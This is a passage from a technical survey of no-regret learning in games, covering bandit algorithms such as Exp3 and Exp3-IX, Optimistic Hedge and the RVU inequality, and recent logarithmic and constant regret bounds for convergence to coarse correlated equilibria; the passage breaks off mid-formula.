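The standard rule for bandit feedback is Exp3, which estimates every action's loss (1 minus its payoff) from the one payoff the player sees, then applies Hedge to the estimates. If the player draws action a, which had probability xᵗ(a), and suffers a loss ℓ, Exp3 records an estimated loss of ℓ/xᵗ(a) for a and 0 for every other action. This technique, called importance weighting, makes the estimates correct on average. For example, if an action with probability 0.1 has a loss of 0.5, its estimate is 5 in the tenth of cases where the player draws it and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5.

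The estimates vary a great deal, and this increases the regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, bound it by ln m/η plus η/2 times the expected total, over all rounds, of

Σₐ xᵗ(a) · (estimated loss of a)².

The player draws a with probability xᵗ(a), and the squared estimate is then at most 1/xᵗ(a)². Action a therefore adds at most xᵗ(a) · xᵗ(a)/xᵗ(a)² = 1 on average, and all the actions together add at most m per round. The bound becomes ln m/η + ηmT/2, and with the best step size it is

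√(2mT ln m).

This is 2√m times Hedge's bound, so Exp3 needs 4m times as many rounds: 460,517 for ten actions and an error of 0.01.

No rule can avoid the factor of √m. Suppose a coin toss determines whether each action's payoff is 1 or 0, and one unknown action's coin is biased in its favor by order √(m/T). At least one action gets no more than T/m trials, which is too few to tell whether its coin is the biased one. The player can therefore miss the better action for much of the game, with total regret of order T · √(m/T) = √(mT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a lower bound of √(mT)/20.

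### Which regret the conversion needs

Exp3's bound is on the pseudo-regret, which compares the player with the action that is best on average over all the ways the game might have gone:

maxₐ E[Σₜ (uᵢ(a, sᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵗ))].

In the expected regret, the maximum is inside the expectation, so the best action can differ between runs of the game. The expected regret is never smaller than the pseudo-regret. For the players who toss coins in every round, the pseudo-regret is 0 and the expected regret is 0.80√T.

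Players can play terribly and still have a pseudo-regret of 0. Suppose each player of matching pennies tosses a coin before the first round and plays that side forever. Averaged over the coin tosses, the players and every fixed action earn 0, so both pseudo-regrets are 0. But in any single run, one player loses every round and could gain 2 per round by switching, so the gap is 2. Each player has a regret of 2T in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, so each player's expected regret is T.

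Pseudo-regret does determine the gap of one distribution, the average of the empirical distributions over all possible runs. This gap equals the largest average pseudo-regret because payoffs are linear in the joint distribution. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding equation for the players' expected average strategies in two-player zero-sum games. A mediator could draw from the averaged distribution by simulating a new run of the learning process for each draw, but players who have learned only once have no access to it.

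To show that a single run has produced an ε-CCE, we must bound every player's regret in that run. Since the run is random, the bound can hold only with high probability. Bounding each player's expected regret is not enough, because the gap depends on the largest regret. In the coin-tossing example, each player's average regret has a mean of 0.008, but the mean gap is 0.017.

Plain Exp3 has no such high-probability guarantee, because an action with a tiny probability can produce an enormous loss estimate. Making the player occasionally explore every action does not solve the problem by itself. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that the variance of an action's total estimated loss can still be of order T^(3/2). The standard deviation is then of order T^(3/4), which is larger than the √T regret one wants to prove.

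In *Explore no more*, Neu (2015) divides the loss by xᵗ(a) + γ instead of xᵗ(a), for a small γ > 0. The estimates are then slightly too low on average but never exceed 1/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, no action's total estimated loss exceeds its true total by more than ln(m/δ)/(2γ). The resulting rule, Exp3-IX, has realised regret of at most about 2√(2mT ln(m/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. The best earlier bound had 5.15 in place of 2√2, so it required more than three times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. Replacing δ by δ/n makes the bound hold for all n players at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ the empirical distribution is an ε-CCE after about 8m ln(nm/δ)/ε² rounds.

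The table compares these guarantees for two players with ten actions each and an error of 0.01.

| What players see | Rule | Distribution with the guarantee | Confidence | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs of all actions | Hedge | Average play | Certain | 11,513 |
| Expected payoffs of all actions | Hedge | Empirical distribution | 99% | 247,000 |
| Others' drawn actions | Hedge | Empirical distribution | 99% | 73,000 |
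| Own payoff only | Exp3 | Average over all possible runs | Certain | 460,517 |
| Own payoff only | Exp3-IX | Empirical distribution | 99% | 6.1 million |

### Faster rates under noise

Rules with constant regret rely on exact expected payoffs. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, note that without this feedback, standard information-theoretic lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases. The biased coins give one such lower bound, because self-play is the same as one player facing m coins when all the other players have only one action and payoffs are noisy. Even for average play in two-player zero-sum games, the best worst-case rate under bandit feedback is 1/√T, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026).

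But the worst case changes with T, because the bias of the best coin shrinks as the game gets longer. In a fixed game it does not shrink. If an action is worse than the best one by Δ, a player needs about ln T/Δ² trials to rule it out, each at a cost of Δ, so the pseudo-regret is of order ln T/Δ. Ito and colleagues obtained a similar bound in 2025 for zero-sum games in which both players use Tsallis-INF, a bandit rule with a different weighting formula from Exp3. Each player's pseudo-regret is of order

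c₁ log T + √(c₂T),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. If the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, c₂ is 0 and the averaged distribution approaches equilibrium at a rate of log T/T. If every equilibrium is mixed, the bound usually keeps its √T term, though c₂ can be much smaller than the number of actions. They describe games with more players and general payoffs as a more challenging setting for these techniques.

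For general games, *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) gives a partial result about a different disturbance, in which players depart from the prescribed rule. If everyone follows the rule, swap regret is of order nm^(5/2) log T. When others depart from it, a player who follows it has additional regret that grows with the square root of the total departure, up to a limit of order m√(T log T). A few departures therefore add little regret, but departures in every round can bring the rate back to roughly 1/√T.

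The regret players can achieve also depends on the form of the noise. Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback*, studied a class of continuous games that includes those with convex–concave payoffs. They found that constant regret is possible if the noise is multiplicative, meaning it scales with the quantity being estimated. With additive noise, the guarantees were similar to those against arbitrary opponents. Sampling errors do not generally disappear near an equilibrium, as the coin-tossing players show.

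Other recent results achieve logarithmic rates against arbitrary opponents by changing the benchmark. In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare the player's payoff with the best payoff that a pure strategy can guarantee in a zero-sum game, and prove bounds of order log T for many games. In *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) uses the game's value, the payoff that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. Nash regret is the shortfall from this value. Zhang's rule keeps it at order log² T in any fixed zero-sum game if the player sees the opponent's actions. Otherwise, the worst-case Nash regret is of order √T, even over a fixed finite set of games with two actions per player.

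These bounds cannot be used in the conversion because their benchmarks are too low. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies always plays heads and the player tosses a coin each round. The player's expected payoff is 0, which equals the value of the game, so the expected Nash regret is 0. Playing heads every round would have matched the opponent and earned T, so the expected external regret is T.

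Players who want their current strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium face slower rates still. For uncoupled rules in zero-sum games with bandit feedback, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Harder Path* that the best possible rate for the last round's strategies is of order T^(−1/4). They give two rules that achieve it up to logarithmic factors. The rate is better in some games with more structure. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) studies players who choose among shared resources, such as roads, and see the costs and the number of users of the ones they chose. If all players use the proposed rule, the most anyone could gain by deviating from the current strategies falls as T^(−1/3) in expectation. The bound on expected realised regret is of order T^(2/3), so the bound on average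 regret also falls as T^(−1/3), more slowly than the 1/√T that Exp3-IX guarantees.

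## Faster rates when every player predicts the next payoffs

The 1/√T rate is the best possible when payoffs are arbitrary or noisy. In self-play with full-information feedback, players can approach equilibrium much faster, because each player's payoffs change only as fast as the other players' strategies do.

To measure this, let dᵢᵗ be player i's movement in round t, meaning the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities since the round before. Let vᵢᵗ be the variation in their payoffs, meaning the largest change in the expected payoff of any one of their actions. The others randomise independently, so the distribution of their joint actions changes by no more than their movements put together:

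vᵢᵗ ≤ Σ dⱼᵗ, summing over all players j other than i.

Suppose driver 2 at the crossing raises the probability of going from 0.50 to 0.52, a total change of 0.04 across the two actions. Driver 1's expected payoff falls by 0.02 for going and by 0.01 for stopping. Under a Hedge-like rule with a small step size η, no player's probabilities change by more than order η in a round, so the last payoffs are a good forecast of the next ones.

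### Counting the last payoffs twice

Optimistic Hedge adds this forecast to the past totals. In round t it plays action a with probability proportional to

exp(η · [Gᵗ⁻¹(a) + gᵗ⁻¹(a)]),

where Gᵗ⁻¹(a) already includes gᵗ⁻¹(a), so the latest payoff counts twice. From one round to the next, the rule multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η · [2gᵗ(a) − gᵗ⁻¹(a)]) and rescales.

The table repeats the earlier example in which driver 1 has η = 1 and driver 2 goes once and then stops.

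| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 2's action | Go | Stop | Stop | |
| Probability of going, Hedge | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| Probability of going, Optimistic Hedge | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.562 | 0.622 |

The forecast is wrong in round 2, when driver 2 switches, and right in round 3. Over the three rounds the two rules earn almost the same, 1.859 and 1.860. Prediction helps only if the opponent changes slowly, and driver 2 does not do so here.

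The idea came from two-player zero-sum games. In 2011, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim found the first uncoupled rule for these games with a rate near 1/T, using a complicated method from optimisation. Two years later, Rakhlin and Sridharan got the same rate from a standard rule by counting the last payoffs twice. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) extended the method to any number of players and arbitrary payoffs in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*. They remark that people in experiments also give extra weight to recent events.

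### The RVU inequality

Their main tool is a regret bound called RVU, for "regret bounded by variation in utilities". For Optimistic Hedge it takes the form

Reg(T) ≤ ln m / η + η Σₜ (vᵗ)² − (1/(8η)) Σₜ (dᵗ)².

A player has little regret if their payoffs vary little, and the bound on regret falls as the player moves more. The bound holds for any sequence of payoffs. The first round has no past payoffs to predict from, which adds at most η to the bound, a term we ignore below.

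The proof compares the player's strategy xᵗ with yᵗ, the strategy that plain Hedge would choose if it had already seen round t. Write |x − y| for the sum of the absolute differences between two strategies' probabilities. Syrgkanis and colleagues show that regret is at most

ln m / η + Σₜ vᵗ · |yᵗ − xᵗ| − (1/(2η)) Σₜ (|xᵗ − yᵗ|² + |xᵗ − yᵗ⁻¹|²).

The first sum comes from wrong predictions. If the prediction were perfect, vᵗ would be 0 and xᵗ would equal yᵗ. The second sum arises because each strategy maximises a strongly curved function, so any other strategy falls short of the maximum by at least its squared distance from the maximiser divided by 2η.

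For any numbers v and w, vw ≤ ηv² + w²/(4η). Applying this to the first sum leaves η Σ (vᵗ)² and cancels half of each |xᵗ − yᵗ|² term. At least 1/(4η) times the squared distances of both kinds remains to be subtracted. The triangle inequality, applied to xᵗ⁻¹, yᵗ⁻¹ and xᵗ, gives (dᵗ)² ≤ 2|xᵗ⁻¹ − yᵗ⁻¹|² + 2|xᵗ − yᵗ⁻¹|², which yields the last term of the RVU inequality.

Plain Hedge corresponds to predicting payoffs of zero. The middle term then contains the squared payoffs instead of the squared changes in payoffs, so it grows in proportion to T even if the payoffs never change.

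### A regret of T^(1/4)

Under Optimistic Hedge a player moves by at most 2η in a round, so nobody's payoffs vary by more than 2η(n − 1). Substituting this into the RVU inequality and dropping the last term gives

Regᵢ(T) ≤ ln m / η + 4(n − 1)²η³T.

The first term falls with η and the second rises with its cube, so they balance when η is of order T^(−1/4). With η = 1/(√(n − 1) · T^(1/4)), the bound becomes

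Regᵢ(T) ≤ (ln m + 4) · √(n − 1) · T^(1/4),

and average play is a CCE with error of order T^(−3/4). For two players with ten actions each, this guarantees an error of 0.01 after about 5,400 rounds and an error of 0.001 after about 116,000. That is about half and a tenth of the rounds that Hedge's bound requires, so the gain is already visible at moderate accuracy, which is not true of most of the later bounds.

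Syrgkanis and colleagues also simulated an auction with four bidders and four items. In each round, every bidder chose one item and bid a whole number from 1 to 20 for it, and the highest bidder for each item paid their bid. With a step size of 0.1 for both algorithms, the largest individual regret was far lower under Optimistic Hedge than under Hedge. Bids under Hedge followed a sawtooth pattern like one seen in early search advertising auctions, while bids under Optimistic Hedge were much steadier.

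The small-movement argument fails if the other players do not cooperate. Syrgkanis and colleagues add a safeguard that tracks the total squared variation in a player's payoffs. Whenever this total exceeds a limit, the player doubles the limit, lowers the step size if necessary and restarts. Regret is then of order √T against any opponents and T^(1/4) in self-play, up to logarithmic factors in both cases.

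### Why a small sum of regrets is not enough

The T^(1/4) derivation throws away the last term of the RVU inequality. If we keep it and add up the inequalities for all players, the result looks much better. A player's squared variation is at most (n − 1) times the sum of the others' squared movements, so

Σᵢ (vᵢᵗ)² ≤ (n − 1)² Σᵢ (dᵢᵗ)².

With η = 1/(√8 · (n − 1)), the subtracted movement terms cancel the variation terms completely, and the sum of all players' regrets is at most

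√8 · n(n − 1) ln m,

however long the game lasts. For two players with ten actions each, this is about 13.

But the CCE gap depends on the largest regret, and regrets of 1,013 and −1,000 also sum to 13. The RVU inequality suggests how this could happen, since a player who moves a lot lowers their own bound but makes everyone else's payoffs vary. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) calls it an open question whether the RVU inequality alone can give the best possible individual regret.

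The difficulty disappears if the sum of the regrets cannot be negative, as in a two-player zero-sum game. Take η = 1/4, and let S be the sum of both players' squared movements over all rounds. Adding the two RVU inequalities gives

0 ≤ Reg₁(T) + Reg₂(T) ≤ 8 ln m − S/4,

so S is at most 32 ln m. Each player's payoffs therefore vary little in total, and the RVU inequality for that player alone gives a regret of at most 4 ln m + S/4 ≤ 12 ln m. In a general game the sum can fall in proportion to T, and then this argument puts no limit on S. Researchers have since found several ways around the problem.

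### Two players who move each other

For two players, Chen and Peng lowered the regret to order T^(1/6) by using the fact that each player's payoffs depend on only one opponent. They first proved that Optimistic Hedge rarely moves much while payoffs are stable. A player's total squared movement is at most of order

ln m + η Σₜ vᵗ,

where vᵗ is the variation in that player's own payoffs.

Now consider player 2's regret. The variation in player 2's payoffs comes from player 1's movement, which this lemma bounds by the variation in player 1's payoffs, v₁ᵗ. That variation in turn is at most player 2's own movement, which the RVU inequality subtracts. Up to constant factors, each round adds

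η²v₁ᵗ − (v₁ᵗ)²/η

to player 2's regret. This expression is largest when v₁ᵗ is of order η³, and its value there is of order η⁵. The total regret is therefore of order ln m/η + η⁵T, compared with ln m/η + η³T before. Balancing the terms gives η = (ln m/T)^(1/6), a regret of order T^(1/6) · (ln m)^(5/6) and an error of order T^(−5/6).

The two-player argument fails with a third player because player 1 may be moving in response to player 3, and player 2's RVU inequality has no negative term for player 3's movement.

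### Differences of differences

In *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) proved the first regret bound for any number of players that grows more slowly than every positive power of T. If all players use Optimistic Hedge with a step size of order 1/(n log⁴ T), each player's regret is at most of order n ln m · log⁴ T.

They start from a version of the RVU inequality in which all the terms concern one player. Let Varₜ(z) be the variance of z(a) when the player draws action a from xᵗ. In a form with simple constants, which Dagan and colleagues prove for step sizes up to 1/8,

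Reg(T) ≤ ln m / η + (2η/3) Σₜ Varₜ(gᵗ − gᵗ⁻¹) − (η/3) Σₜ Varₜ(gᵗ⁻¹).

The subtracted term now measures the differences between the payoffs of actions that the player is likely to choose, rather than the movement those differences cause. If the first sum is at most B more than half the second, then regret is at most ln m/η + 2ηB/3. This bound no longer depends on the other players' regrets, so a large negative regret for another player does not weaken it.

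The remaining step is to show that payoffs change little from round to round compared with their size, which is not true of all sequences. For example, if one action's advantage over another alternates between 1 and −1, it changes by 2 each round, and the forecast is always wrong. Dagan and colleagues calculate that a small, regular oscillation in payoffs lowers regret if its period is longer than about six rounds and raises it if the period is shorter.

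Daskalakis and colleagues rule out fast oscillations by bounding higher-order differences. The first-order difference of a sequence is its change from one round to the next, and the order-h difference is the change in the order-(h − 1) difference. They bound these differences one order at a time, starting from the lowest. Order-h differences in a player's payoffs are at most as large as those in the opponents' strategies. Strategies depend smoothly on η times the accumulated payoffs, and taking one difference of the accumulated payoffs gives a single round's payoff. Order-h differences in strategies are therefore at most about η times the order-(h − 1) differences in payoffs. Each increase in h multiplies the bound by a constant times nη and by another factor that grows with h. When h reaches about log T, the differences are negligible.

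The second half of the proof works back down. For a sequence W whose end joins up with its beginning, let S₀, S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the squares of W, of its first-order differences and of its second-order differences. Then

S₁ ≤ √(S₀ · S₂).

If S₂ is at most αS₁, then S₁ is at most αS₀. Repeating this step from order log T down to order 1 shows that the payoffs' changes are small compared with the payoffs. The full proof also has to handle a sequence whose ends do not join up and a variance whose weights change with the player's strategy.

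The rate of log⁴ T/T is much better than T^(−3/4) for very large T, but even without constants, ln⁴ T is larger than √T until T reaches about 200 billion. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) adds that the constants in this bound are very large and that its proof requires T to be larger than a big constant times n log⁴ T.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, extended the method to correlated equilibrium (CE). The usual rules for reaching a CE require computing the stationary distribution of a Markov chain in every round, which makes higher-order differences hard to control. They avoided this difficulty by showing that one such rule behaves exactly like an external-regret rule that chooses among directed trees whose nodes are the player's actions. Average play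 then approaches a CE with the same order of error, n ln m · log⁴ T/T.

### Regret that cannot be negative

Swap regret is never negative, because replacing every action with itself is an allowed swap and gains zero. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, used this to carry over the argument from zero-sum games. They proved an RVU inequality for swap regret and summed it over the players. Since the swap regrets sum to at least zero, the sum of all squared movements is at most of order log T, and each player's swap regret is at most of order n · m^(5/2) · log T. This also bounds external regret, and the proof doesn't need higher-order differences.

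Players in this system move less and less on average, but their strategies need not converge. For example, if players move a distance of 1/√t in round t, the squared distances add up to about ln T over T rounds, while the total distance grows as √T. The strategies can therefore keep cycling, more and more slowly.

*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) replaces external regret, which can be negative, with a quantity that cannot. After each round, every action gets an adjusted payoff, equal to its payoff minus the player's own expected payoff. The player's strategy then earns 0, and an action's adjusted payoffs add up to the player's regret against that action. In an extension called lifting, the player chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 along with a strategy x, and the pair (λ, x) earns λ times the adjusted payoff of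 x.

In hindsight, the best fixed pair is the best action with λ = 1 if the regret against it is positive, and any pair with λ = 0 otherwise. The lifted regret is therefore

max(Reg(T), 0).

Lifted regrets are never negative, so a bound on their sum also bounds each one and each player's ordinary regret.

The players apply an optimistic rule to the pairs. The rule uses logarithms of the probabilities to keep strategies away from the extremes, instead of the entropy that leads to Hedge's exponential weights. This makes small probabilities change slowly in relative terms, and the proof uses this to get from the pairs back to the strategies. A fixed action gives every other action probability 0, where the logarithm is infinite, so the proof compares the player with a nearby strategy that gives the other actions probabilities of order 1/T. The logarithms then contribute about ln T for each of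 the m actions. Each player's regret is of order nm log T.

The method also covers games where players choose from a continuous range, such as firms deciding how much to produce. In a normal-form game, however, its factor of m is worse than the ln m in earlier bounds.

### Slowing down players who do too well

For a given λ, the strategy that maximises the lifted objective is the one an ordinary rule would choose with step size ηλ. Lifting therefore amounts to changing the step size during play. If a player's regret is strongly negative, meaning they are far ahead of every fixed action, λ falls and the player reacts more slowly. If the lead shrinks, λ rises again.

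*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* applies this control to Optimistic Hedge. Slowing down the players who are doing too well prevents regrets from becoming very negative and keeps those players' movements from disturbing everyone else. Each player's regret is of order n ln² m · log T. With 1,000 actions, the factor ln² m is about 48, roughly 20 times smaller than the corresponding factor in Farina and colleagues' bound. The bound holds at every T, so the players don't need to decide in advance how long to play.

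Soleymani and colleagues then showed that the same control speeds up a large family of optimistic rules and that different players can use different members of the family. The family includes lifting with logarithms and the cautious version of Optimistic Hedge. Regret is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against arbitrary opponents. Practitioners had already used step sizes that rise and fall, for example under the slogan "win or learn fast", which means being cautious when winning. According to Soleymani and colleagues, the first proof that such changes help came with the cautious version of Optimistic Hedge.

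### Back to plain Optimistic Hedge

These changes complicate each round because the player has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the step size or the strategy. Ha showed in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (September 2026) that a logarithmic bound is possible without them. Plain Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size of order 1/(√n log T) has regret of order √n ln m · log T.

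The proof follows Daskalakis and colleagues but tracks a better quantity. For each pair of actions a and b, Ha multiplies the difference between their last payoffs by √(xᵗ(a) · xᵗ(b)). The squares of these weighted gaps add up to exactly the variance that the RVU inequality subtracts, so the changing probabilities are already part of the sequence. The order-k differences of the weighted gaps are at most of order

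(R√n · η)ᵏ · k!

for some constant R. Since k! is smaller than kᵏ, these differences become tiny at an order k of about log T as long as √n · η is below a small constant divided by log T. The earlier proof had a larger factor in place of k! and so needed a smaller step size. As the main term of the regret bound is ln m/η, a larger step size directly lowers the bound.

Ha also replaces the descent through the orders with a single comparison. Any sequence is a sum of slow and fast waves. Slow waves change little from round to round compared with their size, and fast waves would show up in the high-order differences, which are tiny. The regret bound that results is

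ln m / η + C + C · ηT · exp(−c/(√n · η)),

with constants C and c that do not depend on the game. The last term would grow in proportion to T for a fixed η, but a step size of order 1/(√n log T) makes the exponential small enough to cancel T.

The table shows how the bounds depend on T and the size of the game, omitting constant factors. The last column gives the size factor for four players with 1,000 actions each, except for the two-player bound.

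| Work | Rule | Growth with T | Size factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | Optimistic Hedge | T^(1/4) | √n ln m | 14 |
| Chen and Peng | Optimistic Hedge, two players | T^(1/6) | (ln m)^(5/6) | 5 |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Optimistic Hedge | log⁴ T | n ln m | 28 |
| Farina and colleagues | Lifted rule with logarithms | log T | nm | 4,000 |
| Soleymani and colleagues | Cautious Optimistic Hedge | log T | n ln² m | 191 |
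| Ha | Optimistic Hedge | log T | √n ln m | 14 |

Ha's bound has the best growth in the table and the smallest size factor of any bound for more than two players, but its constants are large. In their shorter proof of the same result, Dagan and colleagues give an explicit step size of 1/(8704√n log T). For two players with ten actions each, the resulting guarantee becomes better than Hedge's only after about 500 billion rounds, and better than the T^(1/4) bound only after about 2 × 10²¹. Nobody tried to make these constants small, and actual regrets are probably far lower. But for any number of rounds that someone could play, the older T^(1/4) bound is still the better proven guarantee for Optimistic Hedge.

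Ha later proved that plain Optimistic Hedge can keep regret below a constant independent of T. The next section covers such bounds and their limits.

### When negative regret helps

Negative regret complicates these proofs, but it strengthens the resulting equilibrium. It underlies the result of Anagnostides and colleagues, described earlier, that two players using optimistic mirror descent either come near a Nash equilibrium or end up with a strong CCE. The proof relies on the last term of the RVU inequality, which other researchers had used only to cancel the term before it.

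If both players move little in a round relative to the step size η, each is close to playing a best reply, so they are near a Nash equilibrium. Players who never come within order ε of one must keep moving, and over T rounds their squared movements add up to at least order ε²η²T. The RVU bound on a player's regret has a negative term proportional to that player's squared movements divided by η, so the player who moves more has a regret of at most about −ε²ηT.

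The other player has to move too, because if only one player moved, that player's payoff would keep rising, which can't last long when payoffs are bounded. The slower player's squared movements therefore add up to at least order ε⁴η²T. With η of order ε² or smaller, this movement outweighs the variation in that player's payoffs, and both regrets are at most about −ε⁴ηT.

The argument requires a smoothness condition that Optimistic Hedge does not meet. It does cover optimistic gradient descent, in which a player shifts their probabilities in proportion to the payoffs and then moves to the nearest valid strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues tested this rule on a small game.

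| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses each action with probability 1/3, and player 2 chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Player 1 expects 0.25 and player 2 expects 0.333. With a step size of 0.1, both learners had negative regret after about 60 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, average play put 98% of its probability on the six profiles in which one player earns 1 and the other 0. Player 1 earned 0.479 on average, compared with 0.327 for the best fixed action, and player 2 earned 0.503, compared with 0.342. The CCE gap was about −0.15, and the lowest possible gap is about −0.21. Even when the players started close to the Nash equilibrium, they moved away from it and earned more.

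Larger games showed both outcomes. In the card game Goofspiel, the players seemed to approach a Nash equilibrium for about 600 rounds but then moved away, and after 5,000 rounds their average play was a CCE with a gap of about −0.06. In two other games that are not zero-sum, Sheriff and Battleship, the strategies approached a Nash equilibrium.

The result does not extend to all games with three players. Suppose the third player's payoffs do not depend on what the other two do. That player cannot do better than always playing their best action, so they have positive regret if they play a worse action in any round. The CCE gap is then positive no matter how far the first two players stay from equilibrium.

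## Regret that stays bounded and the 1/T rate

If no player's regret ever exceeds a constant K, average play after T rounds is a CCE with error at most K/T. The bounds in the previous section had an extra factor of log T. In August and September 2026, researchers removed that factor for every finite game, provided that all players follow the prescribed rule and see their exact expected payoffs after each round.

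No rule can beat the 1/T rate in the worst case if players don't know their own payoffs at the start. In the first round, a player's rule gives at least one of their m actions a probability of at most 1/m. Suppose that this action always pays 1 and every other action pays 0. The player's regret is then at least 1 − 1/m however well they play afterwards, so the error is at least (1 − 1/m)/T. The open questions were whether regret could be kept below a constant and how that constant would depend on the size of the game.

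### Clairvoyant Multiplicative Weights

Optimistic rules guess that the next payoffs will equal the last ones. Piliouras, Sim and Skoulakis (2022), in *Beyond Time-Average Convergence*, asked what happens if the guess is always right. Under their rule, Clairvoyant Multiplicative Weights, a player's strategies satisfy

xᵗ(a) = xᵗ⁻¹(a) · exp(η · gᵗ(a)) / Σ_b xᵗ⁻¹(b) · exp(η · gᵗ(b)),

where gᵗ(a) is the payoff of action a against the others' strategies in the same round t. The definition is circular, since everyone's strategy in round t depends on everyone else's, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution.

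A small change to the proof of Hedge's bound shows why regret stays constant. With the same potential Φₜ as before,

Φₜ₋₁ / Φₜ = Σₐ xᵗ(a) · exp(−η · gᵗ(a)) ≥ exp(−η · cᵗ),

where cᵗ is the player's expected payoff in round t. The inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The potential therefore grows by at most exp(η · cᵗ) per round, without the extra factor of exp(η²/8) that Hedge pays, and regret is at most ln m/η for every T.

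A very large η would make this bound tiny, but solving the equation would then amount to computing a Nash equilibrium. If η is below 1/(n − 1), the equation is easy to solve by iteration. The procedure starts from any strategies, calculates the payoffs, applies one step of Hedge to the old strategies and repeats. Each iteration shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor of at least 1/(η(n − 1)).

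Players can carry out each repetition as a round of play. With η = 1/(2n), each round at least halves the distance to the solution, so about log₂ T rounds bring the players close enough. They then play the result in one extra round, use its payoffs to update their reference strategies, and start again. Counting only these extra rounds, each player's regret is at most 12n ln m.

The bound doesn't cover the rounds in between, when the players are still searching for the solution. T rounds of play therefore give only about T/log₂ T useful profiles. The mixture of these profiles, which gives weight 0 to all the remaining rounds, has an error of about 12n ln m · log₂ T/T. The rule has no guarantee against players who don't follow it, and Piliouras and colleagues present it as a way to compute a CCE rather than as a model of how self-interested players behave.

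### Predicting from many past rounds

*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) introduced ECHO-OFTRL, the first rule with constant regret over all rounds. Within days, Abbadi and colleagues independently completed HOOD, a similar rule with a much smaller regret bound. Both rules combine predictions based on many past rounds with lifting, which replaces a player's regret by max(Reg(T), 0).

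Lifting alone does not give a constant regret bound. The bound subtracts the movement of the pair (λ, x) that a lifted player chooses, but when the player is far ahead and λ is small, x can move a lot while the pair moves little. The subtracted term may then be too small to offset the disturbance to the other players' payoffs. HOOD makes players less sensitive to payoffs when λ is small. The square of a player's sensitivity is at most of order η²λ, and the square of the movement of x can be as large as η/λ times the movement of the pair, so λ cancels when the two are multiplied.

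To use this cancellation, we need terms that contain the same player twice. In a game with three players, player 1's payoffs change because, say, player 2 moves. Player 2's movement is roughly their sensitivity times their latest payoffs, and those payoffs change because player 3 moves. Player 3's payoffs may in turn change because player 1 moves. Each additional difference of the payoff sequence adds one link to this chain. After all three players have appeared, the next link must repeat one of them, and the cancellation then controls the term. With n players, n + 1 differences are enough, so the order of the prediction grows with the number of players.

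The rule therefore needs a prediction whose error is a high-order difference. Predicting the last payoff gives an error equal to the first-order difference, and extending a straight line through the last two payoffs gives an error equal to the second-order difference. Continuing to higher orders is dangerous because, when a payoff alternates between two values, its order-n difference can be 2ⁿ times as large as the payoff itself.

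Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a method from signal processing. They use a moving average of past payoffs as a first prediction, a second moving average to track the errors of the first, a third to track the errors that remain, and so on up to n. The final prediction is the sum of all n averages, each of which gives its newest observation a weight of 1/n. For ten players, the largest magnification falls from 1,024 to about 1.7. HOOD gets a similar effect by mixing each past payoff with the player's prediction of it.

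HOOD's step size is 1/(60(n + 1)³), because the number of chains multiplies at each link and the step size has to outweigh this growth. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's regret is at most

22.5(n + 1)³ · (16 + 4 ln m + ln² m).

The ECHO-OFTRL bound is C(n + 1)²¹ · (1 + ln(m + 1))⁴, where C is an unspecified constant. For three players with ten actions each, this is about 6 × 10¹⁴ times C. Liu and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents, so the bound mainly shows that constant regret is possible.

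HOOD players can protect themselves against opponents who don't follow the rule by monitoring their own regret. If it ever exceeds the bound, they switch permanently to a rule with regret of order √T against any opponents. In self-play the switch never happens. The same precaution would work for any rule whose bound is known exactly, so it can't be used with ECHO-OFTRL until someone calculates C.

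### Multiplying by the last payoff

Later in September, Soleymani and Piliouras showed that the last round is enough. Their rule, Multiplicatively Optimistic Regret Matching or MORM, keeps a running total of each action's adjusted payoff (its payoff minus the player's own), so the largest total is the player's regret. Each total determines a positive weight w(a), and the player chooses action a with probability proportional to

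w(a) · (1 + 4η · u(a)),

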